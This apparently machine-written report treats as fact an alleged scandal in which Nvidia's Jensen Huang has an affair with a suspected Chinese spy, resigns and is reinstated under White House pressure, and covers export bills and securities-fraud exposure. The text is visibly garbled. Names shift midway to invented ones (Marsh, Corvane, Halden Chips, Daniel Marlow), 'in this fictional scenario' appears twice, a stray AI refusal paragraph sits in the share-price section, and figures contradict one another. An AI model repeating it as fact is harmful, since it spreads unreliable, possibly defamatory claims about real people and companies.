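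Huang told the senators in his written statement that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, but he had been warning about the effects of American policy on China's chip industry since at least May 2023. He may have understood the trade politics and overlooked the espionage. However, Mollman and Feldman report that Senator Katie Britt did not accept that he was naive and suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance.

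### The new rules and the bills in Congress

The exposure of the relationship has helped those who want tighter controls, whatever effect Alice Huang had on policy before October 2026. On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule aims to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips abroad. Data centres and exporters must now check whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

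The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Megaspeed had operations or projects in the first four. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get the licences. The department used a procedure that let it skip the usual notice and comment, and a later administration could rewrite the rule in much the same way.

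Congress could bind the president more firmly. Lawmakers want to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access through overseas data centres, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
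- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

These terms come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act, under which ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

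The tracking bill may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, read the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March and found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits were only one of several methods the department could choose. The text calls the audits "periodic" but does not say they must be unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. It also gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

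These bills predate the scandal, which revived them. By July 2026, more than three months before the first report about Alice Huang, lawmakers had moved the three measures towards the defence bill and Beijing had denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal mainly weakened the opposition. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal writes that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill.

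Trump would find it hard to veto the measures if they were part of the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that the president needs the bill for military spending and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. His advocacy may make him optimistic, but the estimate looks reasonable, and perhaps low now that Scott has agreed.

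Nvidia is less able to oppose export restrictions than it was a year ago. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Huang now says in his Senate statement that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which is close to the act's purpose. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, then asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

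As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that it could come within days. The Gain AI Act also reached the Senate's version of the defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December.

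## Huang's resignation and reinstatement

Nvidia's board declared its confidence in Huang on 8 November 2026, accepted his resignation on 11 November and voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. The directors have given brief reasons for reinstating him and almost none for the other two decisions.

### What a board has to decide

A chief executive who is having an affair with a customer's executive has a conflict of interest even if he never does the customer a favour. Nvidia cannot make enough of its best chips, so supplying Megaspeed could mean making another buyer wait, and the directors need to know that he is choosing in Nvidia's interest. A chief executive can usually resolve such a conflict easily by telling the board and having someone else handle the account. Jensen Huang told nobody, and in 2025 he attended a meeting with a Megaspeed lawyer about Singapore's investigation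 of Alice Huang.

The American department store chain Kohl's fired its chief executive, Ashley Buchanan, in 2025 after outside lawyers found that he had steered business to a vendor on unusually generous terms without disclosing his personal relationship with its founder. Nobody has shown that Huang gave Megaspeed better terms than other customers, so his case is less serious than Buchanan's on that point.

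Huang was also bound by Nvidia's code of conduct. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires each listed company to publish a code for all its directors, executives and staff. Under a definition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the code must promote the ethical handling of "actual or apparent conflicts of interest between personal and professional relationships". Only the board can excuse a senior executive from the code, and it must disclose any waiver within four business days. The board can hardly have granted Huang a waiver for his relationship with Alice Huang, since he has sworn that nobody at the company knew about it.

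The same rules apply to his relationship with a senior Nvidia employee, which he acknowledged at the Senate hearing. According to *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times had reported on 11 November that the executive reported to him. A boss influences a subordinate's pay and promotion, so the subordinate may not feel free to refuse him, and colleagues may suspect favouritism whether or not there is any. Companies usually respond by giving one of the two a different manager, but everyone ultimately answers to the chief executive, so the board has to step in. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in 2018 over a past consensual relationship with an employee, which broke a company rule for managers.

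Huang conceded the general point in his prepared Senate statement. Huang wrote that his "affairs" had brought turmoil to Nvidia and that he "fell short of the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA". He did not say which standards he meant.

Concealment can matter more to a board than the broken rules. Directors meet only a few times a year and rely on the chief executive and his staff for much of what they know about the company. In this fictional scenario, the chief executive hid an affair from his general counsel while the lawyer was dealing with a government inquiry into a related customer. The directors then had to ask whether they could trust him to tell them about other embarrassing matters.

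The security risk was the issue the directors were least able to judge. Directors can have lawyers review contracts and emails, but they cannot demand to see what US intelligence agencies have overheard, so they had to rely heavily on the government, whatever they thought of its motives.

### How Huang came to resign

On 8 November, two days after the Financial Times reported the romance, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The board said it had "confidence in Jensen" and "no reason to believe" that national security or the company's secrets had suffered, although the inquiry into that question was only starting. Huang apologised to his staff the same day in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, writing that there was "no excuse for what I did".

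On 10 November Nvidia announced that its independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The board accepted Huang's resignation the next day, according to a filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. It thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" and made Colette Kress, its finance chief since 2013, interim chief executive while she kept her existing job. It said it would consider internal and external candidates for the permanent post. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

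Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* that it is unclear which scandal Huang resigned over. The dates weakly suggest it was the one involving his subordinate. The directors already knew about the reports on Alice Huang when they declared their confidence in him on 8 November, and the report about the subordinate appeared on the day they accepted his resignation. But other damaging news had come out in between, including the New York Times's account of Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department's investigators, and Nvidia's shares were falling. The directors may simply have found their statement of confidence harder to defend each day.

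It is also unclear how voluntary the resignation was. Nvidia says that Huang resigned, but Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado who specialises in corporate governance, thinks the board pushed him to. She told Rogelberg that the directors could otherwise have been held liable for failing in their oversight.

### From refusal to reinstatement

Huang soon offered to come back, and the board turned him down. On 17 November, on a call with financial analysts about Nvidia's quarterly results, Jones, the board's chair, said that the directors had accepted the resignation unanimously and did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Investors had good reason to take this as final, since Jones had told the market directly and left no obvious room to reverse the decision.

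Trump had already begun to argue for Huang's return. Mollman quotes his remarks in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On 16 November, asked whether Huang should return, Trump said, "I would not mind that. I think he learned a big lesson." On Friday 20 November he said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". He added that he had discussed Huang with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and said Xi had called Huang a brilliant man. Xi's praise proves nothing about Huang, but it was unlikely to reassure directors worried about Chinese intelligence.

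On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Huang's return would be best for Nvidia and the country. The board reportedly met that night. The next morning, shortly before Nvidia announced anything, Trump told a PBS reporter by telephone that Huang was "back where he should be". When she asked what he meant, he said, "Yep, well, he will be soon hopefully" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

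Nvidia then announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Kress went back to being only finance chief, and Jones stayed as chair. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang told staff he was "terribly sorry".

### Nvidia's stated reasons

Nvidia gave two reasons for the decision. After discussions and meetings with Huang, the board was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". It was also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not name the officials or describe their evidence.

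The directors must have changed their minds because of his candour, the government's assurance, or both, since nobody had doubted his ability on 17 November. Both could be honest reasons. If the directors had refused him mainly because they feared that Chinese intelligence had leverage over him, the Justice Department's assurance that it saw no danger would be a good reason to reconsider.

The assurance does not address Marsh's relationship with the employee. Corvane did not mention it when announcing his reinstatement, and it described the continuing inquiry as one into a foreign intelligence effort. If the relationship with a subordinate had cost Marsh his job, the board had not publicly explained why it no longer did. The directors may have dealt with it in their private meetings with him, and they may have had good reason to protect the employee's privacy. They could still have said that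 they had considered a breach of company rules and decided on a penalty short of dismissal.

### What the government did

According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the senators on 3 December that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to the board. Trump's calls put no pressure on anyone but Huang.

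The White House does not dispute that Trump lobbied the board for Huang's return. Trump told CNBC that he had been "speaking to the board directly and indirectly", and a White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, said the president was "totally involved". Semafor also reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, but it cited only one unnamed person.

Accounts of Vance's part differ more. In Huang's Senate account, Vance offered the board access to people who could reassure it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, went further on the evening of the House interview, saying Huang had told lawmakers that Vance called the board "to assure them and convince them to reinstate Jensen". Lotz (2026), in *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*, adds that Vance's office did not respond to a request for comment. Khanna, who opposes the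 administration, was paraphrasing on live television. Still, the two versions are closer than they look, since offering officials who will vouch for Huang's return is a fairly clear sign of wanting him reinstated.

The officials' main argument came from Attorney General Todd Blanche. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), described "a frantic 48 hours" in which the president, the vice president and others relayed Blanche's assurances to directors. According to Trump, as reported by Orton, Blanche said the government had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law, and saw no security risk in his coming back.

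The first claim is consistent with Blanche's public statement on 12 November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy. Prosecutors can be unsure about her and still have no evidence that Jensen Huang committed a crime. But a lack of evidence means much less during an investigation than at the end of one. The department's subpoenas to Nvidia became public only after he was reinstated.

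Blanche's claim that there was no security risk is harder to reconcile with an open inquiry, unless he meant it narrowly. A board deciding whether to rehire someone needs to know about future risk. By late November the affair was public, so nobody could use it for blackmail, and Huang was unlikely to meet Alice Huang again. His return may therefore have added little risk, whatever she had learned from him earlier. But someone who has been careless with secrets may be careless again. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 4 December that Huang was "quite unlikely" to regain his security clearance. The government can sensibly hold a person to a higher standard for nuclear secrets than for running a company, but Wright's remark shows that "no risk" was not every department's view for every purpose.

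### What the directors could know

Kim had been at work for thirteen days when the board voted. A good law firm can secure emails, collect phones and interview a handful of people in that time, but it would have struggled to work through three years of dealings with Megaspeed across several countries, and it could not compel Alice Huang or the company to answer. Nvidia did not say that Kim had reported any findings to the board before the vote.

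In 2022, after an anonymous allegation, BP's board accepted assurances from its chief executive, Bernard Looney, about his past relationships with colleagues. He resigned in September 2023, admitting that he had not been fully transparent. That December, the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it.

Daniel Marlow's statements over the next two weeks do not help the board's case. Eight days after the vote, he told House lawmakers that he could not recall a great deal. He then gave the Senate a different answer about whether he had left Clara Voss alone with his phone and laptop. He may have been more candid with his directors in private, where he was not under oath and his lawyers had less reason to urge caution. Either the directors knew of a possible leak when they said his return carried no risk, or he had not told them about the devices and they had misjudged his candour.

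The New York Times published its report on Alice Huang's contacts with Chinese intelligence on 22 November, the same day as Trump's appeal. The directors could check the report only by asking the officials who were urging them to reinstate Jensen Huang.

The board also made the inquiry harder to run well by reinstating Huang before it ended. Employees have less reason to speak freely about him now that he is their boss again. The lawyers report to independent directors who have publicly stated "every confidence in Jensen", so an adverse finding would embarrass them. Nvidia says that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion" and that Huang fully supports it. The directors could have protected the inquiry better by keeping Kress in charge until Kim reported. Or they could have brought Huang back to run engineering while Kress kept control of sales and compliance, but Nvidia announced no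 such condition.

### Whether the board gave in

Huang also faced calls to return from outside the White House. Shareholders, thousands of employees and many Silicon Valley figures wanted him back, according to The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia*. Elon Musk lobbied for him. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had never known the technology world to be "more unanimous about anything". Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that some investors feared Nvidia would stop supporting the many smaller AI companies it invests in and supplies. Nvidia's shares, which had fallen sharply, jumped by about a third on the news of his return.

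The directors had poor alternatives to reinstating Huang, although Dan Ives, an investment manager quoted by Nolan, went too far in saying the board "had no choice". Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years, and according to Rogelberg the board had no clear succession plan. Kress knew the finances as well as anyone, but she was doing two jobs, and a search for a permanent chief executive for a company this size would probably have taken many months. The directors deserve some of the blame for letting Huang become nearly irreplaceable, since planning for a successor is one of a board's basic duties and he is 63.

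A board can reverse itself like this without a president's help. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them, then reinstated him within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that his conduct had not required it. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board as part of the deal for his return. Nvidia's chair, who had ruled out Huang's return on Tuesday, welcomed him back the following Monday.

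Trump's part was still exceptional. The Wall Street Journal wrote that no president had ever campaigned like this to "bend a company board to his will", and Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, ranks it among the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history. The administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and takes a share of the revenue from some of them. Its Justice Department is investigating chip diversion by one of Nvidia's customers. Because the government has this power over Nvidia's business, a request from Trump puts pressure on the company even without a threat.

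The administration seems to have pushed for Huang's return mainly for economic reasons. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) attributes the push to fear that Nvidia's troubles could damage the economy. If that is right, the officials who vouched for Huang on national security had a strong reason unrelated to security to want him back, and the directors should have given their assurances less weight.

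Lipton sees the assurance chiefly as legal protection. She told Rogelberg that Huang's return became inevitable once the directors were no longer "legally vulnerable". Trump told CNBC that the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that the administration gave it, "at least with everything we know". Rogelberg reads these remarks as apparently promising the board exemption from liability, which is more than Trump said. In any case, a president cannot stop private shareholders from suing. The assurance did give the directors a record showing that they had asked the right people before they voted. Delaware law, which governs Nvidia, protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with care, but officials who call to argue for one side fit that description badly.

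On the public evidence, the charge that the board yielded to pressure is probably true, but it is not clear whose pressure mattered most. The directors abandoned a firm public position in six days, under pressure from the markets, the staff and the president to reinstate Huang, when their own lawyers had hardly started work. They may well have been right that Nvidia is better off with him. That would justify bringing him back eventually, but it does little to explain why they could not wait for Kim. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has called for Congress to subpoena the directors, who are the only people who can say what persuaded them.

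Huang now owes his job partly to Trump, who decides what Nvidia may sell. He told House lawmakers that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration, and said of Trump, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." He could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either man, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Khanna said that, by Huang's account, "someone from the White House" had asked him to contribute to the president's ballroom, and that he gave the money while the administration was reviewing its chip export policy. Huang said the donation and the review were unconnected.

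### What Nvidia has changed

Besides appointing a chair and opening the inquiry, Nvidia has announced several lasting changes:

- **A National Security and Export Control Committee** of the board, made up only of independent directors, oversees trade compliance and security risks. It is hiring its own lawyers, who will bring in security advisers.
- **A chief compliance officer**, a post Nvidia had never had, will oversee compliance across the company and report to the board's governance committee. Nvidia said on 23 November that it was starting to look for someone.
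- **A vice president of global intelligence** is another new post, which Huang told the Senate would help lead the work on export compliance.
- **The chief security officer** will report directly to Huang, who has also promised stronger physical and computer security and better training.

The most useful of these changes is that the compliance officer reports to independent directors and can take a problem to them without asking Huang first. Nvidia already had a team checking customers, but the lawyer who dealt with the government over Megaspeed worked for a chief executive with a hidden interest in the case.

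The security chief now reports directly to Huang, which is a mixed improvement. The change gives security more weight inside the company, and Huang will hear warnings that might previously have stopped a few levels below him. But in this scandal the chief executive was himself the security problem. A security chief who learned that Huang had taken his usual laptop to Shanghai, or was seeing a customer's executive there, would have to confront his own boss. Nvidia could fix this by having the security chief also report to the new board committee, as it has done in effect for compliance.

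None of the announced changes deals with succession. Nvidia opened a search for a permanent chief executive on 12 November but did not include it in its plans on 23 November. If Huang had to leave again, the board would face much the same choice with the same shortage of candidates.

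## What Nvidia owed its investors

On 9 November 2026, the day after Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, a shareholder named Mark Kistenmacher sued him and Nvidia in a federal court in California. Kistenmacher has proposed a class action, so that he can sue on behalf of other shareholders as well. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hit with lawsuit over affair* (Cameron, 2026) reports that he accuses Nvidia of inflating its share price by hiding the affair, and alleges that the national security concerns were "a material risk to the Company's reputation and business prospects". Tom's Hardware's *Law firm files class-action lawsuit against Nvidia* reports that other law firms were looking into similar cases.

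Bad news about a listed company nearly always brings such a suit. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, has a rule of thumb that every bad thing a public company does, or that happens to it, is also securities fraud. But in *Is Murder Securities Fraud?*, Levine (2025) adds that it is fraud only "if the company is lying to investors about the bad thing". Shareholders therefore have no claim over the relationship itself unless they can point to a false or misleading statement. The obvious candidate is Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo's statement on 29 October that Jensen Huang's dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected".

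### Silence and half-truths

The main American rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's statements misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed in April 2024 that silence alone does not break this part of the rule. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert. That is a half-truth, which the rule covers, whereas telling them nothing would be a pure omission. Levine (2024), in *Silence Is Not Securities Fraud*, sums up the usual shareholder complaint as "you didn't tell us about the bad thing in advance". Under the Court's ruling, that complaint fails unless the shareholders can point to something the company said.

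Nvidia has no general duty to tell investors about its chief executive's private life. SEC rules require companies to disclose large transactions in which an executive or a close relative has a material interest, but a romantic partner who lives elsewhere does not count as a relative. A company can generally decline to comment on an executive's relationships, but if it does comment, it must not mislead investors.

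Mark Hurd's resignation as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 led to a similar case. Hurd left after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor, and shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting a code of ethics he was breaking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them in 2017 because a code sets out how people ought to behave and does not promise that they will. Kistenmacher will therefore struggle to base a claim on Nvidia's code of conduct. Rizzo's sentence is more useful to him because it made a factual claim about Huang's behavior.

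### The October statement in court

Rizzo's sentence was misleading on any ordinary reading, but Nvidia could argue that "not unusual" is too vague to count as a statement of fact.

In this fictional scenario, the fact that Halden Chips left out must also be material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Most executives' affairs would fail this test. Chief executive Martin Vale's probably passes, because it could cost Halden a leader it had no clear plan to replace, and because the woman had run a customer that was under federal investigation. Halden's best reply is that a newspaper had already reported the "close relationship" and the suspicion of spying on 29 October, and that investors hardly cared. Its shares were rallying within days. But they fell once Vale had admitted infidelity, so either the romance was important news or investors had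 doubted the first report, perhaps partly because of Halden's response.

Shareholders must then show that the speaker meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. On 1 December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told a conference that she expected the company to file its quarterly report on time, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Nvidia missed the deadline three days later. If Kress believed what she said, she was wrong but did not commit fraud. Early in the case, usually before seeing any of the company's documents, a shareholder must present facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.

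If the alleged affair took place, Huang knew about it, even though Rizzo apparently made an honest mistake. The Ninth Circuit does not usually combine one employee's words with another's knowledge. But in a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, it treated what the top executives knew as the company's own knowledge, and in 2015 it attributed a chief executive's fraud to the company he was stealing from. Under those precedents, Nvidia probably could not defend itself by pointing to its spokesman's ignorance.

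Marsh's personal liability is less certain. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, and Marsh has not said whether he saw Ellis's wording beforehand. An email in which he approved it would be strong evidence against him. Without one, shareholders could still try to hold him liable as the person who controlled Corvane. He may answer that he hid the affair to protect his marriage and never thought about investors. That would explain his silence, but the chief executive of such a valuable company could hardly have failed to see that shareholders would read a public statement about him.

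Few shareholders had probably read Rizzo's sentence before buying, but they could still claim to have relied on it. Courts presume that the price of a heavily traded share reflects all public statements, so anyone who paid the market price relied on them indirectly. The presumption helps only people who bought after the statement and before the truth came out. That period lasted little more than a week, because the Financial Times reported the romance on 6 November. Someone who bought shares in the summer would need an earlier false statement.

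### What the share price shows

Buyers must also show that the truth coming out caused their losses. This may be the hardest part of the case, because Nvidia's shares were already falling.

The first report seems to have had little effect. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 1.57 percent on 29 October (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Nasdaq Leads the Selling*, 2026) and another 2.86 percent the next day in a broad sell-off (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.8% as Tech Leads Broad Market Sell-Off*, 2026). Nvidia ended that week at about $209, judging by its 10.7 percent loss the following week.

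Most of that loss came on Thursday 5 November, before the Financial Times published its report of a romance. Nvidia fell 9.26 percent that day and lost about $447 billion in value. *黄仁勋出轨！英伟达瞬间大跌近5%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes the fall to worries about AI spending, regulation after the midterm elections and high share prices. On Friday the shares closed at $186.64 (Rahman, *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*, 2026).

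*NVDA fell on the election, then fell again* (Mark, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 4.3 percent on Monday 9 November, the first trading day after Huang's admission. *Nvidia Shares Fall 3.8% as Board Inquiry Draws Market Attention* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 1.9 percent at 10:30 that morning. Mowshowitz put Nvidia's shortfall against the Nasdaq at roughly 7 percent.

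I can't write this paragraph as fact because I know of no evidence that Jensen Huang had a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy or resigned over one. If you have published reports, I can write the section from them. I could also write it about a fictional company and CEO, or explain what US securities law requires a company to tell investors when its CEO is under investigation.

1. Nvidia fell 4.34 percent to $166.19, so it had closed at $173.73 the day before.
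2. The S&P 500 fell 0.35 percent. If Nvidia had done the same, it would have closed at $173.12.
3. The difference is $6.93 a share. Nvidia has about 24.1 billion shares, so it lost about $167 billion relative to the market.

The estimate of Nvidia's loss depends heavily on the benchmark. Its competitors AMD and Broadcom both rose by more than 5 percent that day, and measured against them Nvidia lost over $400 billion. That comparison exaggerates the damage because some investors were probably moving their money from Nvidia to its rivals.

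It is also doubtful how much of the $167 billion the October statement could have caused. On the evening of 11 November, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 9 percent after a report that Huang had also had an affair with an executive who reported to him, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价盘后跌幅扩大至9%* (2026). Rizzo had said nothing about that relationship. The fall on 9 November fits Kistenmacher's case better, but even then investors were reacting to several things at once, including the reports that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang. An expert witness would have to separate the effect of the romance from the effect of the spying allegation.

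The longer decline cannot all be due to the scandal. Nvidia traded at about $226 in mid-May and had lost 26 percent by 12 November. The shares had kept rising until 6 October, when Nvidia's value approached $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). From that day to 12 November, the Nasdaq lost 8 percent. AI shares had been swinging for weeks on doubts about the boom before anyone reported on the relationship, according to Choe's *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high* (28 October 2026).

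Nvidia's shares were already about 24 percent below their October record by 5 November and almost 45 percent below it on 4 December, so more than half of the fall came before the Financial Times article. Some later losses also had other causes. On 20 November the shares dropped more than 11 percent, but the Nasdaq fell more than 4.5 percent that day, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*.

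Nvidia's shares rose by about a third when Huang returned on 23 November, which is good evidence that anything likely to cost him his job was material. The rise could also reduce what Nvidia has to pay, because a 1995 law limits damages using the average share price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. Counted from 6 November, that period runs until early February 2027.

People who sold just before the jump have a different grievance. On 17 November, Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and anyone who believed him and sold on the 20th missed the rise on the next trading day. Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers. But a statement of intention is false only if the speaker does not hold it, so the sellers would need evidence that the directors were already planning to bring Huang back.

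### Claims about Megaspeed

Shareholders could also sue over what Nvidia said about its sales, whether or not the alleged relationship took place. In October 2025 the company said it had no reason to suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips, although it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed or was about to. Investors could reasonably call that a half-truth.

This claim has two advantages over the one about the October 2026 statement. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, knew about the block, so shareholders would not have to rely on Huang's private knowledge. It also covers people who bought over more than a year. But Nvidia may really have had no evidence of diversion, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted anything.

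Megaspeed's reported purchases of $2 billion were small for Nvidia, at less than 2 percent of its current quarterly revenue. The risk of fines or of losing export licences could matter to investors, however. Companies usually warn about such risks in their annual reports, but the Ninth Circuit said in the Alphabet case that a warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it has already happened. Shareholders would therefore want to compare Nvidia's warnings about export controls with what its lawyers knew about the Megaspeed inquiry at the time.

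In 2022 Nvidia paid the SEC $5.5 million to settle charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was driving its gaming revenue. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. Almazora (2026), in *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action*, recalls the settlement and notes that in 2025 Nvidia stopped listing revenue from Singapore in its international sales disclosures. The change made it harder for investors to follow sales in the country where Megaspeed was based, but it is not fraud unless the remaining figures were misleading.

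### The SEC and the late quarterly report

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the SEC was investigating Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Huang pitches Nvidia comeback, WSJ reports SEC probing the chipmaker* (2026). Almazora describes a civil inquiry, partly into whether the company's disclosures misled investors. Later reports said that the SEC was also looking at Nvidia's accounting. A New York Times report cited in The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) said that inquiry was in its early stages. The SEC's task is easier than Kistenmacher's because it does not have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money.

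On 4 December Corvane gave both of them new material. It told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time because it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. Corvane blamed senior managers, who had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy required, according to *Corvane material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Lund* (Hale, 2026). The shares fell 7.8 percent that day, the day after chief executive Daniel Roe's Senate hearing, on a report that the filing would probably be late, according to *Corvane's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (Market Ledger, 2026).

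A company that finds a serious flaw in its financial controls may tell investors to stop relying on management's earlier conclusion about those controls, and on its auditor's report on them. This can help shareholders who sue, because the company has withdrawn a statement it made in a formal filing. They would still have to prove the other elements of their claim, including that the executives who certified the filing knew it was false or were reckless about it.

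The claim has a serious weakness, however. Nvidia says the flaws caused no misstatement in its past accounts. If that is true, investors would have to show that they overpaid for shares even though the published profits were correct. A conclusion about controls is also partly an opinion, and a wrong opinion is not necessarily fraudulent.

### Whether shareholders can sue the directors

Jonah Goldberg of The Dispatch, a conservative magazine, thinks the board exposed Nvidia to "incalculable" shareholder lawsuits by reinstating Huang under political pressure, according to *Nvidia* (Schwartz, 2026). He is probably exaggerating. A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed the company normally has to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. Most large Delaware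 companies also protect their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

Shareholders would therefore have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for instance by knowingly putting something else ahead of Nvidia's interests. Giving in to Trump would not be enough on its own, since he decides what Nvidia may sell, and staying on good terms with him could well be in the company's interest. Shareholders would also find it hard to claim damages for a decision that made the shares jump by a third. That could change if Huang's return later leads to a large fine or the loss of an important licence.

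The charge that they failed to supervise the company is more dangerous for the directors. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports that another investor sued the board and senior executives in a California federal court in November, accusing them of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the alleged affair. Huang has sworn that nobody at Nvidia knew about it, which helps the directors. But Culper's report of May 2026 and the New York Times article on Megaspeed seven months earlier gave them reason to ask.

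They may also have to explain how warnings reached them. Nvidia has disclosed that its staff did not pass hotline reports about Jay Puri, its former sales chief, to the right people (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec*). In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, partly because the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Export compliance is similarly vital to Nvidia, which created a board committee for it only in November 2026. But Nvidia already had staff who checked its customers, and directors are much less likely to lose in court over a poor compliance system than over having none.

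Huang sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia stock in 2025 under a trading plan he had adopted that March. Such plans are a defence against insider trading claims if the executive had no important inside information when he adopted them, so what Huang knew in March matters more than what he knew when the sales began in June. He sold less than 1 percent of his holding, so the sales are weak evidence that he was trying to get out before bad news.

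## The investigations since October 2026

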